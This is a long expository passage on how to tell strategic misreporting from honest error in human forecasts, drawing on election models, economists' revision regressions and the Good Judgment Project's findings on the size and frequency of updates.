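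They had found the same error in an experiment in which 500 people saw news of sixteen different strengths. People overreacted to news that was right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger news. News tends to be weak when the outcome is distant, which would explain the pattern in prices.

Prendergast and Stole predicted that a manager who wants to look like a fast learner will also overreact at first and underreact later. But the same pattern appears in betting prices and among anonymous participants in an experiment, who had nobody to impress. An observer who split Bob's record by time and found this pattern therefore couldn't conclude from the pattern alone that he was managing his reputation.

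### Did election forecasts move too much?

During the last five months of the 2016 US presidential campaign, the website FiveThirtyEight's estimate of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning ranged from 55% to 85%. Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, argued that forecasts like this moved too much to be coherent. He treated a probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the candidate wins. He said that when an election is very uncertain, that price should stay near 50 cents and hardly react to the polls. If the price swings widely, a bettor can buy from the forecaster when it is low and sell back when it is high. He objected in particular to forecasters who went from 48% to 15% while claiming to be uncertain.

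Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, showed that the rule behind this argument is false. He imagined a candidate whose support follows a random walk and whose expected vote share at the start is exactly what she needs to win. Halfway to the election, an honest forecast of her chances is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, no matter how volatile the polls are. Greater volatility pulls the forecast toward 50% for any given lead, but it also produces bigger leads, and the two effects cancel.

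His example agrees with the movement equation. A forecast that starts at 50% and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100% by the halfway point has an expected movement of 1/12 in the first half. The average remaining uncertainty is 1/6, so the total is 1/4, as the equation requires.

The published range was well within what an honest forecaster could produce. Each full swing between 55% and 85%, in either direction, adds 0.09 to the total movement. Even if the forecast had made five of these swings before Clinton lost, its total movement would have been at most about 1.2. The formula that gave the 2.69 cutoff gives a cutoff of about 2.5 for a history that starts at 70%.

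But Clayton proved only that a forecaster who applies the rules of probability consistently will satisfy the martingale property. Taleb had more of a point about whether the election sites did so. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) said they did not expect FiveThirtyEight's forecast, or the one they had helped build for the *Economist*, to have the property, and called this a flaw. The *Economist* model used the current state of the economy without allowing for how it might change before November. They thought a model that allowed for such changes would have been less confident of a Biden victory early in the campaign.

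Polls can drift predictably, as they did toward George H. W. Bush in 1988. A good forecast should include the expected drift from the start. A forecast that only converts today's polls into a probability will be sticky, even if no one intends it.

Small errors in estimated support can also cause a lot of movement. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, Joe Biden needs 51.7% of the two-party vote and is forecast to get 54%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, which gives him about an 87% chance of winning. If the estimate drops by half a point, his chance falls to about 82%. If the estimate moved back and forth by that half point every day for 200 days, the movement would total about 0.7, more than six times the 0.11 that honest forecasts starting at 87% should average.

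Large swings are also weaker evidence against a forecaster than they seem. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) called a swing from 90% to 10% possible but very unlikely. The martingale property implies that a forecast of 90% should fall to 10% at most one time in nine. If it fell more often, the average later forecast would be below 90% even if the forecast rose to 100% in every other case. One such swing would therefore be unremarkable, but regular swings of that size would be evidence against the forecaster.

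Establishing a regular pattern takes a long time. A presidential election forecast that starts at 50% adds only 0.25 to expected movement, so a forecaster would need twelve elections, or 48 years, to reach Augenblick and Rabin's minimum of 3. Forecasts for individual states add little evidence because errors in different states tend to be correlated.

In 2024 Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight and had since left it, made the opposite complaint, that the site's new model barely responded to the polls. According to *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), the model gave each party a 50% chance when the *Economist* gave the Republicans 75%. News organizations can have a motive for such caution. Gelman and colleagues had heard of editors who did not want to "call the race" before the election, whatever their model indicated. The excess-movement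 test could not detect this caution, because a forecast deliberately held at 50% until election day would have no excess movement, whoever won.

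## Telling strategy from honest error in economic forecasts

Economists usually forecast quantities such as inflation or growth, so an observer can't judge the size of their revisions from the forecasts alone and has to compare each revision with the outcome. If inflation tends to come in above the forecasts an economist has just raised and below the ones she has just lowered, her revisions are too small. Researchers have made this comparison for thousands of forecasts and agree on many of the results, but not on whether the forecasters were misreporting or mistaken.

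### Regressing errors on revisions

The standard test takes the forecast error, which is the outcome *x* minus the forecast, and fits the line

$$x-f_t=a+b\,(f_t-f_{t-1})+\text{noise}$$

where $f_t$ is the latest forecast and $f_{t-1}$ is the previous forecast of the same quantity. An honest forecaster who updates correctly should have a slope *b* of zero. She knows her own revision, so if it could predict her error, she would already have corrected the forecast. A positive slope means that her revisions are too small, and a negative slope means that they are too large.

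The test also works for probabilities. If Bob believes the probability is 50% but only cuts his forecast from 75% to 70%, his revision is −5 points and his average error is −20 points, so his slope is 4. This slope equals *λ*, the weight he puts on avoiding embarrassment, and the same calculation gives *λ* in every later month. However, a sincere forecaster who updates too slowly could have the same slope.

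Negative slopes are just as ambiguous. In the earlier growth example, the consensus was 2%, a forecaster's own research pointed to 4%, and the two were equally reliable, so her honest forecast was 3%. In a large contest she would publish 3.24%. Her revision from the consensus would be 1.24 points and her average error would be −0.24 points, which gives a slope of −0.19. But she would also publish 3.24% if she sincerely believed her research was 1.62 times as precise as it is.

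Careless mistakes can also produce a negative slope. If an economist types 3.2% instead of 3.0%, her revision is 0.2 points too high and her error is 0.2 points too low. Random mistakes with a third of the variance of her genuine revisions would give an otherwise perfect forecaster a slope of −0.2. Because of this problem, Gemmi and Valchev repeated their analysis with stricter rules for removing outliers, and the slopes from the standard test moved much closer to zero.

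### Why the average looks sluggish

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found a positive slope when they ran the test on the average forecast of many economists, while Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found mostly negative slopes for individual economists. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found both results in the same data, the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters. For inflation a year ahead, the slope was 1.12 for the average forecast and −0.20 for individuals. The average forecast can therefore appear to be revised too little even when individual economists revise too much.

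In the growth example, if one forecaster's research points to 4%, growth will be 3% on average, because research that far from the consensus is usually partly wrong. But if the research of a hundred forecasters averages 4%, growth will almost certainly be close to 4%, because their separate errors cancel out. None of them can see the others' research, so each is right to move only halfway from the 2% consensus toward their own result. Their average forecast is then 3%, about a point too low.

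| How the forecasters report | Forecast when research points to 4% | Slope for individuals | Slope for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading toward the consensus to look well informed | 2.50% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Honestly, with correct updating | 3.00% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Exaggerating to win a large contest | 3.24% | −0.19 | 0.62 |

A positive slope for the average forecast is therefore not evidence that any individual forecaster's predictions are sticky. Only the last row has the combination of signs that Broer and Kohlhas found. Fitting this simple model to their two slopes implies that forecasters gave their own research a weight of 47% when they should have given it 38%.

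The individual slope is clearly negative across 5,480 forecasts, but it would be hard to detect in one person's record because revisions explained only about 2% of the variation in individual errors. An economist with a typical slope would need roughly 180 quarterly forecasts, or 45 years' worth, to have an even chance of failing the test.

Pooling data from many economists over decades solves that problem but assumes that the economists' habits stay the same. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* describes research with the economist Roman Frydman that concludes these habits change. Broer and Kohlhas's estimates vary too. The individual slope for US growth forecasts was −0.19 over the whole period but only −0.09 after 1992, no longer distinguishable from zero. For euro area growth it was +0.41, though those data begin only in 2000.

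### Imitating the wrong forecasters

Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, looked for evidence of motive in the differences between forecasters. They noted that clients see a forecaster's successive numbers long before they see the outcome. If able forecasters revise in a recognizable way, a weaker one can look able by revising in the same way. But her clients will eventually see her errors too, so she will compromise between being accurate and looking able.

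Suppose news typically justifies a revision of 0.6 points for an able forecaster, who has good information, and 0.3 points for a weaker one. If the weaker forecaster published a revision of 0.5 points, she would overshoot by 0.2 points on average, giving her a slope of −0.4. From her record alone, she would look like someone who sincerely overrates her information.

But if she is imitating able forecasters, her bias should make her look more like them. An observer can check this by finding out whether the accurate forecasters in the group make larger or smaller revisions than the others:

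| Shared bias | Accurate forecasters make larger revisions | Accurate forecasters make smaller revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Revising too much | Fits imitation | Contradicts imitation |
| Revising too little | Contradicts imitation | Fits imitation |

Ehrbeck and Waldmann applied this idea to interest-rate forecasts from the late 1980s. The forecasts were biased in directions typical of the forecasters with the largest mean squared errors. A forecaster who understood the market for forecasts would not choose to resemble the least accurate ones, so Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their own models of strategic bias. They considered the result consistent with psychological explanations, in which forecasters believe what they publish.

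This is a clever test because either result was possible, and the actual result went against the researchers' own theory. But it depends on clients knowing how able forecasters behave. If clients mistook dramatic revisions for a sign of ability, an ambitious forecaster would make them even if the most accurate forecasters did not.

Ehrbeck and Waldmann's result is good evidence against the idea that forecasters imitate more able ones, but it is weak evidence against another motive, the wish to stand out. A forecaster who exaggerates to win a contest accepts larger errors in return for a better chance of coming first. In the growth example, if her research and the public estimate are each typically off by 1 point, publishing 3.24% instead of 3% raises her expected squared error by about 11%. If some forecasters care more about winning than others, those who exaggerate most will tend to be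 among the least accurate. This strategy should therefore also produce a bias that is typical of inaccurate forecasters.

### Which side of the consensus

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) tested for herding and exaggeration among stock analysts. They calculated the share of forecasts above the consensus that turned out too high and the share of those below it that turned out too low, then averaged the two. For honest forecasters who update correctly, the average should be about 50%, because a good forecast is as likely to be too high as too low.

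In the growth example with typical errors of 1 point, the forecaster who shades her number to 2.5% would have a forecast that is too high only 24% of the time, while the contestant's forecast of 3.24% would be too high 63% of the time. The test averages the share of high forecasts that are too high and the share of low forecasts that are too low, which protects it from shocks that affect everyone. A surprise recession, for example, raises the first share but lowers the second.

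The analysts overshot more than half the time, so they were exaggerating their differences from the consensus rather than herding. With this measure, we can identify the direction of the distortion without relying on revisions, which is useful because two analysts can make similar forecasts simply because they read the same reports. But an analyst who sincerely overrates her own research will also overshoot more than half the time.

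### How forecasters react to public news

To narrow down the explanations, Broer and Kohlhas compared individual forecasters' errors with signals that everyone could see, such as the previous quarter's consensus, the latest inflation figure and the unemployment rate. A forecaster who uses a signal correctly should make errors that the signal doesn't predict.

Forecasters seemed to overreact to the previous consensus and the latest inflation figure, but to underreact to unemployment and the exchange rate. Forecasters who used every signal correctly would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of producing such a pattern.

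Broer and Kohlhas argued that the main strategic models can't produce this pattern. A forecaster in a contest gives too much weight to her own research, but she has no reason to misread public information. Her research sometimes points to a higher figure than the public evidence does and sometimes to a lower one, so she exaggerates in both directions. Averaged over many occasions with the same public evidence, these exaggerations cancel, so the public evidence can't be used to predict her errors. Broer and Kohlhas found the same for models in which forecasters imitate more able ones. The psychological theory that Bordalo and colleagues favored also fails, because it predicts overreaction to all news.

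Broer and Kohlhas's own explanation is that overconfident forecasters think their research is more precise than it is and better than everyone else's. There is some direct evidence of both kinds of overconfidence. Broer and Kohlhas estimated that forecasters' 95% confidence intervals for inflation contained the outcome only 85% of the time, and Giordani and Söderlind (2003) had earlier estimated 72%. In a separate survey, company managers in New Zealand gave answers implying that they considered their own expectations 45% more accurate than their competitors'.

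A forecaster with a low opinion of other people's information can overreact or underreact to the consensus. Suppose the consensus rises by half a point whenever inflation is going to be a point higher. A forecaster who thinks her colleagues are badly informed might expect it to rise by only a quarter of a point. She would then take a half-point rise as a sign that inflation will be two points higher, which pushes her to overreact. But she also thinks the consensus is noisy, so she gives it less weight. Whether she overreacts or underreacts depends on which effect is larger for that signal.

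### Do forecasters want to stand out?

Gemmi and Valchev thought that Broer and Kohlhas had measured the public signal in the wrong way. A consensus of 4% is no news to an economist who forecast 4% last quarter, but it is big news to one who forecast 2%. They therefore used the gap between the previous consensus and the forecaster's own previous forecast, and fitted

$$x-f_t=a+b_1\,(f_t-f_{t-1})+b_2\,(\text{previous consensus}-f_{t-1})+\text{noise}$$

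A positive $b_2$ means the forecaster gave the consensus too little weight compared with her own information. It was positive for all fifteen economic series, from 0.44 for unemployment to 0.93 for state and local government spending. For inflation, $b_2$ was 0.81 and $b_1$ was −0.68. Rerunning Broer and Kohlhas's regression with the gap in place of the consensus itself eliminated the mixed pattern and made every slope positive.

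They explained these results with a model in which a forecaster wants to be close to the truth but far from the average forecast $\bar f$. She chooses *f* to minimize the expected value of

$$(f-x)^2-k\,(f-\bar f)^2$$

where *k* is how much she cares about standing out. If *k* is zero, she reports honestly, and if it is negative, she herds. Gemmi and Valchev estimated an average *k* of about 0.7. With that value, the forecaster in the growth example would publish 3.54% instead of 3%.

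This misreporting can make the consensus more accurate. If growth is going to be 4%, honest forecasts will average 3%, while these exaggerated ones will average 3.54%. Each forecaster makes her own forecast less accurate by relying too much on her own research, but the errors in that research cancel in the average. Gemmi and Valchev estimated that if everyone had reported honestly, the average squared error of the consensus inflation forecast would have been almost three times as large. This may help explain why statistical models so rarely beat the survey's consensus.

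The estimates also imply that disagreement in inflation forecasters' true beliefs was only 6% of the disagreement in their published forecasts. That much posturing would be surprising in a survey that doesn't publish names, which is a reason to doubt that strategy explains the whole pattern.

*The role of stickiness, extrapolation and past consensus forecasts in macroeconomic expectations* (Hagenhoff and Lustenhouwer, 2020) describes forecasters in the same survey who seem not at all eager to stand out. In its model, forecasters stick partly to their old numbers, extrapolate surprises about the current quarter and draw on the previous consensus. The paper estimates that, in the part of the forecast not carried over from their old one, forecasters gave the consensus a weight of 62% to 89% and relied on their own analysis for the rest.

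The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Hagenhoff and Lustenhouwer also found that 20% to 50% of the forecasters would have been more accurate if they had submitted the previous consensus every quarter. For forecasters whose own analysis is that poor, even an 80% weight on the consensus may be too low.

### Overconfidence produces the same numbers

A better measure of public news comes from the survey form. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, noticed that the form prints the latest official figures where economists can hardly miss them, next to the boxes for their forecasts. Each economist had forecast the same figures a quarter earlier, so the researchers could calculate how much each release had surprised her.

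They used these surprises, for fourteen variables at once, to split every revision into three parts. One part came from public news, another from the forecaster's reduced reliance on her old forecast, and the remainder from whatever else she had learned or thought she had learned. Then they checked which parts predicted her errors. Forecasters mostly reacted too little to public news. For every variable, they stayed too close to their old forecasts, and they nearly always reacted too strongly to the remainder.

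If the remainder reflects private research, part of it should be useful and part should be noise. Adam and colleagues separated the two by averaging the remainder across forecasters. For almost every variable, forecasters would have been more accurate if they had replaced their own remainder with this average, so the part specific to each person made forecasts worse.

Overconfidence explains all of this. A forecaster who overrates her research will overreact to it and give official figures too little weight. She will also trust last quarter's forecast too much, because it is partly based on that quarter's research. To match the data, Adam and colleagues had to assume that forecasters underestimate the typical size of the errors in their private information by a factor of two to five.

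But their model assumes that forecasters report what they believe, so it can't show that they do. Adam and colleagues acknowledged this, and listed wanting to stand out as one possible reason for relying too much on private information. In the growth example, an honest forecaster who underestimates the typical error in her research by a factor of two would publish 3.6%, while Gemmi and Valchev's strategic forecaster would publish 3.54%. A regression on numbers this similar is unlikely to show which forecaster believes the number she published.

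### Forecasters who seldom revise

The standard test can miss a forecaster who is reluctant to make any revision, large or small. Baley and Turen's inflation forecasters, who revise rarely but by a lot, are an example. Suppose such a forecaster leaves her published number unchanged until it is far enough from her belief, then moves it all the way to her belief. Her new forecast is then honest, so her revision doesn't predict her error. In periods when she doesn't revise, her revision is zero and contributes nothing to the slope. Her slope is therefore zero, although her forecasts are out of date much of the time.

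A group of these forecasters would still look sluggish on average. If news lowers everyone's belief by 1 point and a fifth of them revise in the first month, the average forecast falls by 0.2 points and remains 0.8 points too high. That gives the average a slope of 4, the same as Bob's, even though everyone who revised went straight to their true belief.

An observer trying to detect these forecasters should examine the months in which they left their forecasts unchanged. If unemployment has been worse than expected since an economist last changed her forecast, an out-of-date forecast will probably prove too low. But an economist who considered the figures each month and sincerely saw no reason to revise her forecast could make the same error. Even when a forecast is out of date, the reason may be innocent. Rerunning a model and getting a new forecast approved takes time, and reluctance to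 spend that time would produce the same long pauses as a fear of looking inconsistent.

How often a survey collects forecasts affects how many go unrevised between rounds. In the quarterly survey that Gemmi and Valchev used, only 2% of growth forecasts and 7% of inflation forecasts showed no meaningful revision, compared with 18% of unemployment forecasts. Infrequent revision therefore can't explain much of what researchers have found in the growth and inflation forecasts.

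### Changing the incentive

Strategy and bias can produce the same numbers, so evidence of motive has to come from comparing situations in which forecasters have different reasons to misreport. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that everything else stays the same, including what the forecasters know and how well they reason.

Anonymous surveys ought to help separate strategy from honest error, because a forecaster can't impress clients with a number they can't trace to her. Gemmi and Valchev noted that errors follow much the same pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which hides its respondents' names, as in the Blue Chip survey, which publishes them. This similarity suggests honest error only if forecasters prepare separate numbers for anonymous surveys, and Marinovic and colleagues had heard from industry experts that they often send the numbers they have already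 prepared for the public. When the European Central Bank asked the panelists in its own anonymous survey, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted their latest available forecast rather than preparing a new one.

If forecasters submit the same number to both surveys, the surveys will match whether that number is strategic or sincere. The comparison would have been informative only if the surveys had differed.

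Lamont found that older economists' forecasts stray further from the consensus, which fits the idea that they do so because their jobs are more secure. But older economists may also have developed their own methods, and those whose bold forecasts failed may have left the profession. Not every later panel of economists shows the pattern.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) had stronger evidence because they measured the incentive as well as the behavior. Inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even allowing for accuracy, and they stayed closer to the consensus. This makes a career motive plausible, but an analyst who knows little should stay close to the consensus anyway. To distinguish the two explanations, one could run the error test on inexperienced analysts alone. If they are sensibly cautious, the outcome should fall above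 and below their forecasts equally often. If they are hiding what they know, the outcome should tend to be further from the consensus than their forecasts were.

Broer and Kohlhas compared US inflation forecasters who worked for financial firms with those who worked elsewhere. The individual slope was −0.38 in both groups. If competition for financial clients caused the exaggeration, one would expect the slopes to differ. But economists at other companies also have reputations, so the two groups' incentives may not differ much.

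Forecasts by Federal Reserve staff offer a sharper contrast, because the staff prepare them for the Fed's own policymakers and don't release them for five years. Gemmi and Valchev repeated their tests on these forecasts for eleven variables and found no sign that the staff revised too much, except in two series on government spending.

This is the best evidence for strategy in the economic surveys, but it has two weaknesses. First, the staff's use of the consensus is harder to judge than their revisions. They too seemed to give the consensus too little weight when forecasting consumer prices, and the estimates for growth and the broader inflation measure are too imprecise to exclude a bias as large as the private forecasters'. Second, the staff differ from private forecasters in more than their incentives. They work as a team and share information, so discussion may correct one person's overconfidence.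 A sincere private forecaster who works alone has no such check.

Gemmi and Valchev's other comparison has a similar problem. Private forecasters underused the previous consensus more than they underused the latest official data. Forecasters who wanted to stand out would do this, but so might forecasters who thought little of their colleagues' ability.

*Biased Forecasts and Voting* considers whether professional forecasters slanted their economic forecasts to influence the Brexit referendum. This motive is easier to isolate than a general wish for a good reputation, because it disappears after the vote and is stronger for institutions with more at stake in the result. An observer can compare the same institutions' forecasts before and after the vote, and compare institutions that had more at stake with those that had less. Overconfidence would not normally appear a few months before a referendum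 and vanish the day after. But the result can also change honest forecasts, so the observer would need to look at forecasts for the outcome each institution had assumed, or at differences between institutions that reacted to the same result.

Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, designed an experiment that gives randomly chosen forecasters in Germany information about the distribution of their peers' forecasts. Because the choice is random, the informed and uninformed groups should start with the same average skill and biases. Any later difference between them must come from learning about their peers' forecasts.

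Even so, economists can use their peers' forecasts as evidence about the economy as well as to stand out or fit in. An honest economist who learns that her forecast is far above the others should probably lower it. One who leaves hers unchanged might want to stand out, or might be sure that the others are wrong. Randomizing the reward instead would test the motive more directly. Researchers could ask every economist to forecast the same number on the same day, telling half of them that the forecast would appear under their names and the other half that nobody would see it and that they would be paid for accuracy. The two groups should have the same knowledge and biases on average, so a consistent gap between their forecasts would have to come from the reward. The European panelists' answers suggest that the payment would have to be large enough for a busy economist to bother producing a second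 number.

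## What the size and frequency of updates say about skill

Forecasting tournaments come closer than economic surveys to rewarding people for publishing what they believe, because they score probabilities against outcomes and most participants have no clients to impress. The Good Judgment Project took part in one tournament for four years and produced the geopolitical forecasts in which Augenblick and Rabin found 20% too much movement. Its researchers wanted to know whether they could recognize good forecasters by how they revised their forecasts, before enough questions had resolved to measure their accuracy.

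### The tournament

The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the project, which won a competition sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Angela Merkel winning the 2013 German election. Each season lasted nine or ten months and had more than 100 questions, and the typical question stayed open about three months.

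The project calculated a Brier score for every day after a volunteer's first forecast, carrying each forecast forward until she changed it. For the days before her first forecast, and for questions she skipped, it used the average score of the others in her experimental group. She therefore had reason to answer whenever she expected to beat that average, and to update as soon as her belief changed. If a question could close early because the event had happened, averaging the daily scores might still have rewarded some exaggeration, as on Good Judgment Open.

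Regardless of accuracy, anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions received a gift certificate worth $150 in the first two seasons and $250 in the last two. But accuracy brought status. A leaderboard showed the fifty best forecasters in each group, and after each season the project named the top 2% "superforecasters" and invited them to work in small teams.

A cutoff like this gives people some reason to gamble, as a prize for the top few does. Luck also affects who makes the cutoff. *Who has the best probabilities?* gives an example in which luck still outweighs skill about 16% of the time after 100 questions, roughly a season's worth.

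### Small steps, frequent steps and no step at all

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of the volunteers, who had worked alone without seeing anyone else's forecasts. Each had revised forecasts on at least ten of the 481 questions. The researchers measured three habits:

- **Frequency** is the number of different forecasts per question, including the first.
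- **Magnitude** is the average size of a revision, ignoring its direction.
- **Confirmation** is the share of forecasts that simply re-enter the previous number.

A forecaster who publishes 25%, re-enters 25%, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has a frequency of 3, a magnitude of 28 points and a confirmation rate of one in four.

Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions in half and used the habits in one half to predict accuracy in the other, so that they would not measure a habit and its supposed benefit on the same questions. They repeated this with fifty different splits. The habits were very stable between the two halves, with correlations of 0.98 for frequency, 0.83 for confirmation and 0.79 for magnitude, all higher than the 0.75 for accuracy itself.

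People who took smaller steps were more accurate, as were people who revised more often. The project's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale used so far. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score about 0.36. An average step of 10 points instead of 20 would improve her predicted score to 0.33, while a step of 31 points would worsen it to 0.39. Making 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7 would also improve it to 0.33.

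Confirmation had a weaker relationship with accuracy. People who often confirmed their forecasts also tended to revise often, and they were less accurate only when compared with others who revised equally often. Still, a confirmation is more informative than silence. A volunteer who re-enters 25% has decided to keep that number, while an economist who leaves her inflation forecast unchanged for six months may not have looked at it.

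Dividing the forecasters at the median step size and median frequency gives four groups:

| Revisions | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

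Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. The Brier score equals the difficulty of the questions (0.583 here) plus calibration error minus discrimination. Discrimination accounted for 0.119 of the 0.140 difference in Brier score between the best and worst groups.

Superforecasters updated more often and in smaller steps than the main sample. After their promotion, they made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question with an average step of 11 points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample. Their forecasts moved further in total, since four revisions of 11 points cover roughly twice the distance of one revision of 20. They had received training and worked in teams, so skill alone may not explain the difference. Among superforecasters, smaller steps predicted better scores about as strongly as in the main sample, but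 the benefit of frequent revision was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why good forecasters take small steps

Suppose two people forecast an event that isn't going to happen. One starts at 10% and the other at 40%, they read the same news, and both end at 5%. The first moved 5 points and the second moved 35. Both responded sensibly, and the second moved more only because her first forecast was worse.

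Atanasov and colleagues found largely this. Small steps strongly predicted an accurate first forecast but only weakly predicted an accurate last one. Update frequency was unrelated to the accuracy of the first forecast but was the best predictor of the accuracy of the last. Frequent updaters also logged in more, clicked on more news stories, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. People who took small steps did better on reasoning tests but didn't follow the news more closely than others.

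The link between step size and accuracy may also depend on the kind of question. Of the questions with a clear status quo, 77% ended with nothing changing, and most questions had a deadline. Someone who knows that most dramatic events don't happen on schedule will start with a low forecast and need only small cuts. On questions that had a deadline and ended in the status quo, step size clearly predicted accuracy. On the rest, the relationship was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, though only 165 people had answered enough of these questions to be included. In fields where news comes in large pieces, such as drug trials, a skilled and honest forecaster might take few but large steps.

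Once a forecaster has a track record, the size of her updates adds little information about her skill. When Atanasov and colleagues controlled for forecasters' accuracy on the other half of the questions, the estimated effect of update size fell by three quarters.

### What an hour of training changed

The project randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training, so its effects are easier to interpret than the correlations. The training covered how to find the historical frequency of similar events, combine conflicting sources, and update on new information. It improved accuracy by about 8–10% in each season.

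Over the four years, trained forecasters' updates were 12% smaller on average, at 19 points instead of 22. They also revised 15% more often, but that difference could have been due to chance. The training did not include instructions to make smaller updates.

Atanasov and colleagues estimated that smaller steps accounted for 29% of the improvement in accuracy, with a margin of error from 9% to 55%. They concluded that training made people update in smaller increments, "which in turn boosted accuracy". The experiment doesn't establish the second half of that conclusion, because the project randomized the training, not the step size. If learning about historical frequencies improves the first forecast, it will reduce both the later steps and the errors, even if smaller steps do nothing for accuracy.

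Their other results fit this reading, and they warned that advising people to take small steps would probably not help.

### Would larger updates have helped?

To find out whether the forecasters moved too little or too much, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each history with every revision between 30% smaller and 30% larger. With 30% larger revisions, the sequence 25%, 45%, 9% becomes 25%, 51%, 4.2%. They then scored only the last forecast. If a history starts at $p_0$ and ends at $p_n$, multiplying its revisions by *k* changes the last forecast to

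$$p_0+k\,(p_n-p_0)$$

unless a number along the way would pass 0% or 100%. The simulation therefore asks whether people ended up far enough from where they started.

On average, forecasters revised slightly too little. Revisions 20–30% larger would have improved the last forecast's Brier score by 0.3%, while smaller revisions would have worsened it by up to 4%. Larger revisions would have helped 65% of the forecasters, and smaller ones would have helped 25%.

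This seems consistent with the finding that forecasters in the same project moved too much, because Atanasov and colleagues found that nearly all the excess movement in their own sample came from people who took large steps. But excess movement also depends on the first forecast and the outcome. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) pointed out in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that the measure treats the outcome as a final revision, so a person whose last forecasts are inaccurate gets a higher total than someone who made identical revisions but ended closer to the truth.

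A forecaster who says 20% for events that happen 40% of the time, and later raises her forecast to 30%, should have raised it to 40%. Although she updated too little, her movement, including the jump to the outcome, averages 0.26, which is more than the 0.16 it should average for a forecast that starts at 20%. A wrong starting probability had little effect on the measure in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations because they used 60% instead of 50%, and the measure gives little weight to errors that close to 50%.

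Changing direction can have the same effect. Going from 25% to 45% to 9% produces over six times as much movement as going straight to 9%, but both histories get the same score in the simulation.

### Later evidence

Most of the later evidence comes from the same tournament. Atanasov and Himmelstein reanalyzed data from the same 515 people and again found that smaller steps predicted accuracy on other questions, with a correlation of 0.45 between step size and error. Closeness to the consensus predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.60. These volunteers couldn't see the consensus, so they hadn't copied it. On a site that displays everyone's forecasts, closeness to the consensus would be much weaker evidence of skill.

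In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several signs of skill among 990 forecasters across the tournament's seasons. Accuracy correlated at 0.57 with smaller steps, 0.52 with the number of forecasts per question, and 0.70 with the previous season's accuracy. The 0.57 correlation is stronger than the earlier result but comes from a less demanding comparison, because Karvetski's team measured step size and accuracy in the same season, whereas Atanasov and colleagues measured them on separate sets of questions. Karvetski's team also adjusted accuracy for how many questions each person answered, which favors active forecasters.

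A real replication would need different forecasters and different questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), used both, drawn from a later IARPA tournament that began in 2017. They mentioned updating as a possible early sign of skill, but their hypotheses were about intelligence, thinking style, knowledge and past accuracy.

### Were the small steps sincere?

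Atanasov and colleagues assumed that forecasts were a reasonable stand-in for beliefs, because the Brier score rewards honesty. That assumption is sensible in a study of skill, but it means their results can't show whether the forecasters were honest.

Bob would look skilled by their measures. His belief fell from 75% to 50%, but he published 70%, then 66%, then 62.8%. His average step is about 4 points and his frequency is 4, which would put him among the people who made small, frequent revisions. An honest forecaster with the same belief would have taken one step of 25 points and looked worse on both measures.

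Two results suggest that few of the small-step forecasters were as sticky as Bob. If Bob's record stopped at 62.8%, making his revisions 30% larger would move his last forecast to 59.1% and improve his expected score by about 3%. For forecasters who took small steps, larger revisions would have improved the last forecast by only 0.7%. This check would not detect Bob's stickiness if his forecast caught up with his belief before the question closed, but the average volunteer made only one revision per question and so had little opportunity to catch up gradually.

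The other result concerns discrimination. Bob's habit can leave him calibrated, but it lowers his discrimination because he gives the same number to events he considers unequally likely. The people who made small, frequent revisions had the best discrimination of the four groups. Both results apply as much to people who are sincerely slow to update as to people who deliberately stick to a number, so neither can show why any particular person moved too little.

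Outside the tournament, forecasters may make small updates for reasons other than accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues contrasted their findings with a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues, in which experts adjusted the output of statistical models for companies. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse, while large ones improved them. Fildes and colleagues suggested that experts might make small changes mainly to show that they were competent and paying attention.

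### Copying the habits of good forecasters

The project's volunteers had no obvious reason to imitate the small-step pattern, because nobody was rewarding it. That could change if employers used the pattern to choose analysts, as Atanasov and colleagues suggested organizations might. Atanasov told general readers in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* that frequent, small revisions were a reliable mark of a good forecaster, so an ambitious analyst can now learn what to imitate. Ehrbeck and Waldmann's theory, in which weaker forecasters copy the revisions of better ones, requires this kind of shared knowledge.

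A forecaster could also copy the pattern of small, frequent updates with little harm to her score. Suppose her belief falls from 75% to 50% during an 81-day question, the median length. Instead of moving straight to 50%, she publishes 70% on the first day and cuts another 5 points on each of the next four. Her average step is now 5 points instead of 25, and she has made six forecasts instead of two. She misreports for four days, which worsens her expected score on the project's scale by less than 0.002, averaged over the whole question, compared with a gap of 0.140 between the best and worst groups.

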